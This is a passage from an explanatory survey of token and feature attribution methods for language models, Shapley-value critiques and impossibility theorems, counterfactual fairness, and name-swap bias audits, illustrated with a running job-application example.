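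Their method, FlashTrace, deals with both problems. It treats the whole answer as one target. This takes little computation because an input token passes the same vector to every later token, so FlashTrace can add up the attention weights first and multiply by that vector once. It then makes the reasoning tokens the target, weighted by the credit they received, and traces that credit further back. FlashTrace was more than 130 times as fast as existing methods. Its scores measure how much of a token's representation flows into the answer, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from a direct causal effect.

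Following only the strongest paths through the reasoning can miss evidence. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model's answer depends on an officer's cap in a photograph. Of 176 image regions, the cap ranked 164th by direct contribution, 51st along the strongest path, and second when they added up all the paths.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the log-probability of one fixed response, including its reasoning, under the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked. A single backward pass then distributes the difference among those tokens. Ordinary gradients describe only very small changes, so DeltaTrace instead uses the change in each operation's output between the two runs, divided by the change in its input. When an operation multiplies two inputs that both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect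 equally.

That equal split is the Shapley value for a single multiplication, but chaining such splits through a network does not produce the Shapley values of the prompt. DeltaTrace runs the model on only two coalitions, the full one and the one with every chosen part masked. In the job example, it would measure the total increase but not the effect of either phrase alone.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took about as long as FlashTrace and did better on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures how fast the response's probability falls. This test gives DeltaTrace an advantage because it uses the same mask symbol and fixed response as DeltaTrace. DeltaTrace also did better in a different kind of test, on four tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments. Its top-ranked tokens included 88% of the relevant ones on average, compared with 77% for FlashTrace.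 Both methods require the model's weights and the full reasoning text, so an auditor of a commercial model that hides its reasoning still has to pay for complete new answers.

### When each coalition is a whole task

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, so evaluating even one coalition can take a lot of computation. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, the written instructions an agent follows for a particular kind of work, such as filling in offer letters. It treated each step of the instructions as a part and the agent's success rate as the payoff. The three skills had 9, 10 and 11 steps, and trying every coalition on three tasks took 10,752 agent runs.

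Their approximate method tests at most $3n^2$ coalitions for a skill with $n$ steps, or 300 for ten steps. It prefers coalitions that differ by one step from several it has already tried, because each of these neighbours provides another comparison without extra runs. With 99 coalitions of a ten-step skill, it obtained 206 comparisons, while sampling random orders produced 130, some of them duplicates. It also came closer to the exact Shapley values than four other estimators when all were limited to few coalitions. At the $3n^2$ limit, a 20-step skill would still need 1,200 coalitions, or 3,600 runs at three tasks each.

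Liu and colleagues found that success fell fastest when they removed the steps with the highest Shapley values. Leave-one-out often gave several steps the same score, since a success rate over three tasks can take only four values. But they measured the fall by averaging over all the coalitions without those steps, and the Shapley values came from the same coalitions, so the test is not independent. Small scores are also hard to interpret, because a single task that goes differently changes a coalition's payoff by 0.33. One sentence of background in the offer-letter skill, for example, scored −0.019. High scores are ambiguous too in a tightly linked procedure, where removing almost any step can make the whole task fail.

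## Do attribution scores show what the model relied on?

Attribution scores can disagree even when they are computed exactly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, but some of the rankings may be wrong. Researchers call scores faithful if they reflect what the model's output depends on, and they have to choose how to test this.

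### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, the researcher removes the parts of the input in order, from highest score to lowest, and records the payoff after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the payoff should fall early. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts in the same order, so the payoff should rise early.

In the job example, the Shapley values rank experience first, leadership second and the name last. Deleting the parts in that order lowers the probability of a recommendation from 0.60 to 0.40, then 0.20, then 0.20, an average of 0.27 over the three steps. The average for a random order is 0.36, so deleting by Shapley rank lowers the probability faster than deleting at random.

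Deletion tests are partly circular when they evaluate attribution methods that also rely on deletion. The first step of a deletion test measures the same thing as leave-one-out, so no other ranking can beat leave-one-out at that step. If deleting a word damages the sentence and the model's output changes because of the damage, the word gets a high score and the test then confirms that score.

Later steps provide more independent evidence because they remove several parts together. Suppose the prompt mentioned Emma's experience twice. Deleting either mention alone would change nothing, so leave-one-out would give both a score of zero, the same as her name. A deletion test based on those scores might remove one mention last, keeping the probability at 0.50 until then, when a better order would have lowered it to 0.20 sooner. Tests with a known answer, such as inserting a sentence that has no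 effect on the output, avoid the circularity, but they cover only parts whose importance the researcher already knows.

For generated text, the test also has to match how the attribution scores were computed. Nguyen recommends changing only the parts that were eligible for credit and measuring the same score that the attribution divided. If that score was the log-probability of the original answer, the researcher should recompute it for that answer rather than generate a new one, which would test a different claim.

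### A broken axiom and a useful ranking

Nguyen ran both tests on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. When the router switches experts partway along the path, the output can jump, and the summed gradients leave out that jump. The attributions then do not sum to the total change in output, which violates the method's completeness axiom, the counterpart to the Shapley value's efficiency axiom.

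Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change, as a percentage of that change. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. An ordinary approximation error would shrink with more steps. When Nguyen fixed the router's selection to the experts used for the real input, the median gap fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The same code produced almost exact sums on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

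The rankings still beat random orderings for 91% of the target tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. An auditor who rejected every attribution that broke the axiom would therefore discard many useful rankings on this model.

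But a random order is easy to beat. In these tests, the model's earlier output tokens could also receive credit, so a ranking could do well by identifying those tokens even if it ordered the words of the prompt badly.

### One score, opposite behaviours

Deletion tests measure the effect of removing a part, but people often use attribution scores to predict the effect of changing it. One study of clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) cites this example and proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

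A model with a single input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline value be 0 and the actual value 1, and compare

$$f(x)=x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2.$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Any method whose scores sum to the total change must therefore give the input a score of 1 in both models. But the slope at the actual value is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and reduces $g$ to 0.88.

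The theorem limits what an attribution method can reveal if the method satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties at once.

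The setting must also meet two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, which moderately large neural networks can do. Then, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. One can construct it by keeping the function fixed near the actual input and changing it elsewhere until it gets the required score.

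Suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. Whatever rule the user adopts, the theorem implies that

$$\min_{\text{rising models}}P(\text{correct})+\min_{\text{falling models}}P(\text{correct})\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1, a half for each kind of model. The same limit applies to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where someone wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to get a better outcome, such as approval for a loan. The other is detecting spurious features, where someone wants to know whether the output responds to an input it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

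This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the scores are misleading in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of one-input models with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on almost all of the recourse and spurious-feature tests. Methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

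These experiments used a fixed rule to interpret the scores, so they don't show whether a person who combined the scores with knowledge of the subject would do better. The 2019 experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite addresses that question more directly than surveys of which highlights people like, and it found no evidence of a benefit from SHAP. For prompts, a strong test would be to show people the scores and ask them to predict the model's answer after a specific edit.

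Shapley values are still correct for the quantity they define, despite the theorem. But the score of 0.25 for "five years' experience" does not show whether six years would be better than five, since the model might treat longer experience as a sign that Emma is overqualified. Nguyen points out that the theorem does not cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because the method is not complete there. The theorem therefore does not prove that Integrated Gradients can fail on OLMoE, but the method may still fail.

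### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To check whether a model is sensitive to one input, they sample random values from the range of interest and see whether the output changes. Suppose the range has width $\delta$, the smallest change worth detecting is $\varepsilon$ and the model's slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ runs, the guaranteed probability of detecting a sensitive model is

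$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and the test never raises a false alarm. If the slope is at most 1, the range is 0.05 and the change is 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs and the same thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be needed to exceed 90%.

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and a language model's answers also vary by chance. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) describe a direct test that allows for both. They replace one token with a close neighbour in embedding space, sample several answers to each version of the prompt, and convert the answers into embeddings. They then compare how similar answers are across the two versions with how similar they are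 within the same version. This gives each token an estimated effect and a p-value, and requires only text access to the model. In one example, the answer to a request for legal advice is sensitive to a person's name, which should be irrelevant. The paper illustrates the test but does not compare it with other methods, so it is unclear how often the test would find a dependence that attribution misses.

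The employer can choose a more meaningful replacement than the nearest neighbour, such as "six years' experience". This would not rank all the parts, but the employer does not need a ranking to answer the question about the extra year.

### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* started a separate dispute by presenting cases in which irrelevant inputs receive credit and relevant ones do not. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who wrote the paper, define relevance in terms of logic. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take, and from which no member can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

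Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the model returns 1. If the first is 0, the model returns −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. Consider a case in which both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. The payoff is the average output over the unknown inputs, with all combinations equally likely:

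| Inputs known | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley values are

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1&=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\\
\phi_2&=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.
\end{aligned}$$

The first input decides the output but scores zero because its two contributions cancel. The second gets credit for its effect when the first input is 0, even though the first input is 1 here. Using a single fixed baseline does not solve the problem. Setting absent inputs to 0, for example, gives the first input a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 1.

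*Explainability is Not a Game* describes a similar case in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. For one student, honours status guarantees the prediction but scores zero, while the student's household and field of study receive credit. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables. It leaves the question of how common these functions are for future research.

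One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers that a score of zero for the deciding input would mislead people under any interpretation. Both positions have some merit. The score of 0.25 has a coherent meaning, since learning that the second input is 1 raises the expected output when the first is unknown. But someone who reads the scores as a ranking of what mattered in this case will put the two inputs in the wrong order. Leave-one-out correctly identifies the relevant input here, giving the first input −0.25 and the second zero.

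The critics have since narrowed their objection. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the payoff function and keeps Shapley's formula. If the payoff is 1 when a coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the first input in the example scores 1 and the second scores 0. Other researchers have proposed different replacements, including one based on measures of voting power, mentioned in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025). Blaming the payoff function brings the critics closer to defenders of Shapley values such as Sundararajan and Najmi, who also consider the choice of payoff decisive.

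The corrected scores are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no efficient general method is known. Any score that reliably separated relevant from irrelevant inputs would be at least as hard to compute, because it would solve the same problem. The definition of relevance also fits language models poorly. When a model samples its answers, even the full prompt rarely guarantees a particular one, so an auditor would have to replace the guarantee with a probability threshold and defend that choice.

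### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A second impossibility theorem concerns inputs that carry much the same information. A lender's data might include both income and the ratio of debt to income. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, take this as their premise and prove that no ranking of the inputs can meet three demands at once:

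- It is faithful, so it agrees with the scores of whichever model it describes.
- It is stable, so it stays the same for every model.
- It is complete, so it always places one of any two inputs above the other.

Here "complete" describes the ranking, not scores that sum to a total. To prove the theorem, suppose the first model gives income a higher score than the ratio, and the second model does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking must keep that order for the second model, which contradicts that model's scores. Ranking the ratio above income contradicts the first model's scores in the same way. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean.

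Allowing ties removes the contradiction. Caraker and colleagues average each input's scores over at least 25 independently trained models and report a tie when the difference between two inputs is too small to be reliable. To measure how often correlated inputs change order, they also trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. But in a set of loan records from Lending Club, the correlated pairs kept their order because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

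An auditor explaining one fixed model does not need the ranking to hold for other models, and without that stability requirement, the theorem does not rule out a faithful and complete ranking. Caraker and colleagues accept that a ranking from a single model is "not wrong" about that model, and object only that it may not replicate. The employer can therefore use scores from one model to study why that model recommended Emma. The theorem becomes relevant if the employer concludes from the ranking that experience matters more than leadership for the job itself, or keeps using the ranking after the supplier replaces the model.

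The evidence that language models have the same problem is preliminary. Caraker and colleagues trained five versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify sentiment, and compared how much attention adjacent words received in ten test sentences. The ranking of the two words by attention was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, and the ranking of "not" and "bad" flipped at a rate of 40%. Attention weights are not Shapley values, and Caraker and colleagues do not claim that their theorem covers attention weights.

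## What does counterfactual fairness require, and is it the right requirement?

The employer cannot learn from attribution scores whether Emma Clarke would have received the same assessment if she had been a man. Counterfactual fairness addresses this question, but applying it means deciding what else about her would have been different. To do this, Kusner and colleagues use a causal model, a set of equations that describe how a person's characteristics affect one another. The equations start from background factors, such as ability, which the other characteristics do not affect and which researchers often cannot observe.

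Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the person's other observed characteristics, $U$ the background factors and $\hat Y$ the model's prediction. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with $X=x$ and $A=a$, every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$,

$$P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\bigr).$$

Both sides of the formula describe the same person. The left side leaves her group as it is, and the right side changes it along with everything that depends on it. Because the formula compares probabilities, it can also apply to a model that samples its answers.

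### Inferring, changing and recomputing

The researcher computes the right side in three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the person's background factors from what is known about her. Action means setting the protected attribute to its new value. Prediction means recomputing every characteristic that the attribute affects and running the model on the result.

Suppose a test score equals ability plus 5 points for members of an advantaged group, and a disadvantaged applicant scores 60. Abduction gives her an ability of 60. Changing her group and recomputing the score gives 65. A college that admits everyone who scores at least 62 rejects her but would have admitted her as a member of the advantaged group, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. An auditor who changed only the group label would miss this, because her score would stay at 60 and the college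 would still reject her.

The college could instead subtract 5 points from advantaged applicants' scores to recover ability, and admit everyone whose ability is at least 58. This rule passes the full test but fails the simple swap:

| Rule | Actual applicant (disadvantaged, 60) | Label swapped (advantaged, 60) | Full counterfactual (advantaged, 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 62 | reject | reject | admit |
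| Ability of at least 58 | admit | reject | admit |

The fair rule has to use the applicant's group. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by car colour will overcharge members of that race. If a linear model also receives race as an input, it can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, and its predictions become counterfactually fair.

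A simpler way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be none. In their law-school study, Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected both admission-test scores and earlier grades. They therefore estimated a hidden factor, "knowledge", and used it to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the inputs. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but its predictions still changed when the researchers simulated a change of race.

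The definition applies to individuals because an average can hide unfairness. A model that strongly favours half the population and strongly penalises the other half may show no average effect. This stricter standard relies on a causal model that researchers cannot fully test. Many sets of equations fit the same data, and Kusner and colleagues accept that even experiments on every variable would not settle which is right. In the test-score example, group membership might add 10 points for half of people and none for the rest. The average effect would still be 5, but the applicant's counterfactual score could be 60 or 70.

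### Swapping words in a text

Nobody has equations for how a job application would have read if its author had belonged to another group. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid the problem by changing only the words that name a group. They studied classifiers that estimate whether an online comment is toxic. One gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. Their requirement, counterfactual token fairness, is

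$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\varepsilon$$

for every text $x$ and every version $x'$ that swaps one identity word for another. Here $f$ is the classifier's output and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate.

Replacing Emma with James while keeping the rest of the text fixed measures only the direct effect of the identity word. It leaves out every effect that runs through the rest of the text. Changing the applicant's group while leaving her score at 60 has the same limitation. The name swap therefore cannot show whether the model passes on disadvantages that shaped Emma's career.

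Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, make the same distinction with a loan applicant. If gender affects income, a man who earns 65,000 would probably have had a different income if he had been a woman. They propose discarding every input that the protected attribute affects and running the classifier on the rest. This avoids guessing what he would have earned as a woman, but it still requires a list of what gender affects. In a job application, gender could affect so many inputs that very little would be left to assess.

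Even the direct effect is hard to remove. Garg and colleagues replaced every identity word with one placeholder. The classifier then wrongly gave the two sentences about gay and straight people the same 61% probability of being toxic. Another method penalised differences between the paired sentences during training. It gave both a probability of 14%, down from 98% for the sentence about gay people but up from 2% for the one about straight people. On non-toxic comments, it cut the average gap between paired versions from 0.140 to 0.002 for the identity words used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for words left out of training. An auditor who tests a few familiar groups therefore learns little about how the model treats others.

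### Counterfactuals written by a language model

One way to restore the missing effects is to have a language model decide what else would change. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared this with changing only the recorded race. They used two data tables, one for predicting urinary tract infections in young children and the other for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Both tables recorded race as one of two values, and a small Llama model rewrote each record for the other value. The researchers told it to change only characteristics with a plausible causal link to race and to avoid stereotypes.

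The researchers then used the pairs to correct the predictor, TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. They recorded how its internal activations differed between the two versions of a record. From these differences they derived a direction in which to shift the activations, a technique called activation steering. They tested each direction on both datasets:

| Source of the pairs | Tested on | Change in the effect of race | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
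|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, infection data | infection | −0.154 | −5.5 |
| Flips, infection data | reoffending | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| Flips, reoffending data | infection | −0.125 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Flips, reoffending data | reoffending | +0.165 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Written, infection data | infection | −0.021 | 0 |
| Written, infection data | reoffending | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| Written, reoffending data | infection | −0.088 | 0 |
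| Written, reoffending data | reoffending | −0.046 | −0.6 (not significant) |

The effect of race is the average difference between the predicted probabilities for the two versions of a record. Flips usually reduced this effect more than written versions did, but they lowered accuracy more and in one case made the effect larger. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a flip can create an unrealistic record, so part of the correction addresses the unrealistic features rather than race. The written versions may also have shown a smaller effect initially, leaving less to reduce. The two sets of pairs differed in size and filtering too, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of more realistic counterfactuals.

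The written versions also depend on the language model's assumptions about race. If it changes a defendant's number of earlier offences, that change implies a particular effect of race on arrests and convictions. Anderson and colleagues checked such changes against causal links that an algorithm inferred from the same data, and rejected 32% of the infection records and 23% of the reoffending records. But the algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes, so they treat the check as a practical substitute for a known causal structure.

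An employer could likewise ask a language model to rewrite Emma's whole application as a man's. If the assessment then changed, the employer would not know how much of the difference came from the assessing model and how much from the rewriting model's assumptions about men's careers. The plain swap covers less, but its result is easier to interpret.

### Can race change while the person stays the same?

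Some critics reject the counterfactual question itself. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it misrepresents what discrimination is. This differs from the more common practical objection that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act. On this view, measuring the effect of race is not enough to identify discrimination, which also requires an account of the social practices that make race what it is and a moral theory of fair treatment.

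In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. If race were a biological trait, a researcher could imagine changing it alone, but they consider that theory scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. They argue that if race is a social category created by history and political power, it cannot vary separately from that context. On that view, it may be incoherent to imagine a Latina applicant with a different race but an otherwise identical life.

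The usual reply is that the tests change a signal of race, not the person. Kusner and colleagues make this reply about randomised names, and Garg and colleagues point out that their own edits change words rather than people's identities. In audit studies of hiring, researchers send employers matched applications under different names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes such studies as a widely accepted gold standard for detecting discrimination. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* reports that philosophers and social scientists have also proposed treating race as a bundle of components that can change separately. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say the focus on perceived race is the predominant view in causal inference research.

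Kasirzadeh and Smart are not persuaded by this reply, because people disagree about what it means to perceive someone's race. But the reply succeeds on a narrow point for tests of language models, since an auditor can replace one name with another and measure the difference in output without any theory of race. The auditor does need a theory to decide which names or other cues signal a group, and whether a difference in the output is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns whether the difference is wrong, and better measurement does not remove that objection.

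Researchers can build part of the judgement into the causal model. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness separate the routes by which race affects an outcome and prohibit only those considered unfair. A college might allow an effect that runs through the applicant's choice of subject but not one that runs through a biased test. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) considers whether this could meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge. This approach would at least make the moral choices visible, but the causal model doesn't determine which routes are fair, so somebody still has to decide. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state such choices, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted and why they held other characteristics fixed.

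### Is it only demographic parity?

A different criticism is that the causal model adds little. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. For example, a college would admit the same share of applicants from each group. An auditor can check demographic parity without a causal model.

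Half of the argument is sound under their assumptions. Suppose ability has the same distribution in both groups. If a college's decision about each applicant would be the same whichever group the applicant belonged to, the college will admit equal shares of the two groups. Unequal shares would therefore show that its rule is not counterfactually fair.

For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They treat its output as an estimate of the person's background factors and define a second predictor that returns this estimate unchanged. Changing the person's group doesn't affect the second predictor, so it satisfies the formula for counterfactual fairness.

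*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) disputes this step. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, argues that an output cannot simply be labelled a background factor. A background factor must stay the same for a given person when that person's group changes, and demographic parity does not guarantee this.

A rule that satisfies demographic parity may or may not be counterfactually fair. Suppose half of the disadvantaged applicants score 50 and half score 60, while half of the advantaged applicants score 55 and half score 65. A college admits the top half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If being in the advantaged group adds 5 points to an applicant's score, each applicant would have been in the same half of the other group, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But the same scores could arise if those who scored 50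 would have scored 65 in the advantaged group and those who scored 60 would have scored 55. The rule would then be counterfactually unfair, because every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

The second case is extreme, but Silva proves the same point for normally distributed scores. Whether a predictor that satisfies parity is also counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores each person would have had in the two groups. No experiment can measure that correlation, because nobody can observe both scores for the same person.

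The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter cite earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed, but they consider a researcher who is free to choose the model. The equivalence between parity and counterfactual fairness fails as a mathematical claim. Silva replies that an equivalence is not worth much if it depends on choosing convenient causal assumptions.

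Rosenblatt and Witter's paper is more persuasive as a warning about practice. They compared three algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simple benchmarks on law-school data and two other datasets. Two of the benchmarks did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of these ranks each person within their own group and assigns them the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. But for one of the three algorithms, Rosenblatt and Witter used every input except the protected attributes, because inputs unaffected by those attributes almost never exist. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace this approach, so the comparison is partly unfair to the original method.

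Silva takes more seriously the criticism that a fair prediction may not help the person it concerns. Suppose a disability halves the time an applicant can study, but she earns the same grades as other applicants. She would have done even better without the disability, and a counterfactually fair predictor can account for this by giving her the same prediction she would have received without it. But if the college then admits her to a demanding course and offers no support, the disability may still cause her to fail. Silva suggests that institutions share that risk, for example by making it easy to transfer to another course.

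### When equal answers are wrong

Sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not to women, so a model that gave both the same answer would be wrong about the law. Kasirzadeh and Smart mention prostate cancer screening as an area where researchers consider it acceptable to take race or gender into account.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected such cases. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In every benchmark, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half call for treating them equally.

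Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts or law. One question asks which item a shop that bans headwear might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The shop may refuse the cap, but religious discrimination law requires it to accommodate the hijab if it reasonably can. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One question asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute the normative answers and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose rather than average all eight.

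They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model picked a group when it should have treated both equally. A model that always treats groups equally has a difference awareness of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness.

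Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests, where 1 is best, but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling three of the larger models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying neither sex was. Encouraging the models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

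Defenders of counterfactual tests can reply that equality is required only where the group should not matter. Garg and colleagues had already made an exception for what they call asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a toxicity classifier should not have to score them equally. Their most heavily equalised classifier, which ignored this exception, missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. The defenders' reply is correct, but an auditor must then decide whether a difference would be justified before testing for one. For Emma's job application the answer is clear, but for medical advice it may require a specialist. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks do not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, and half of them are specific to the United States.

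Later studies raise doubts about what the scores measure. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave the questions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented the answer options in 11 formats and asked for the reasoning either before or after the answer. For a typical model and benchmark, these choices explained about 90% of the variation in difference awareness. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the only other source of variation was the randomness between five repeated runs. The changes in ranking are more worrying: on the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues illustrate, models routinely moved between the top and the bottom when the format changed.

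The low scores may also reflect how the questions are asked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They tested ten models on the four normative benchmarks and split each question into two steps. The model first decided whether the situation called for different treatment, then answered based on that decision. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations.

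However, difference awareness does not penalise a model for calling for different treatment too often, and many of the models did. In the first step, Llama-3-8B called for different treatment on at least 98.9% of the questions in every benchmark, although this was right for only half of them. Kimi-K2.6 did so for 98.9% of questions about offensive phrases and almost none about cultural appropriation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' first-step decisions with the correct ones, the final answers hardly improved on two of the four benchmarks. The higher scores on those two are therefore weak evidence that the models had learned to identify when a difference matters.

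## How can a prompt signal a person's group without changing anything else?

To test whether Emma Clarke's group affects how a model treats her job application, an auditor needs a counterfactual pair, meaning two prompts that differ only in the group they signal. Such pairs are hard to write because almost every cue to a person's group also conveys other information about them.

### From job applications to prompts

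Name swaps come from research on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each employer usually received four CVs, two randomly given distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and two given distinctively African-American names, such as Jamal Jones. CVs with White names received a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. The gap was as large as the benefit of about eight extra years of experience.

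They selected the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but not recognised as such by many people. They used names rather than cues such as membership of a minority organisation because they expected such cues to convey more than race.

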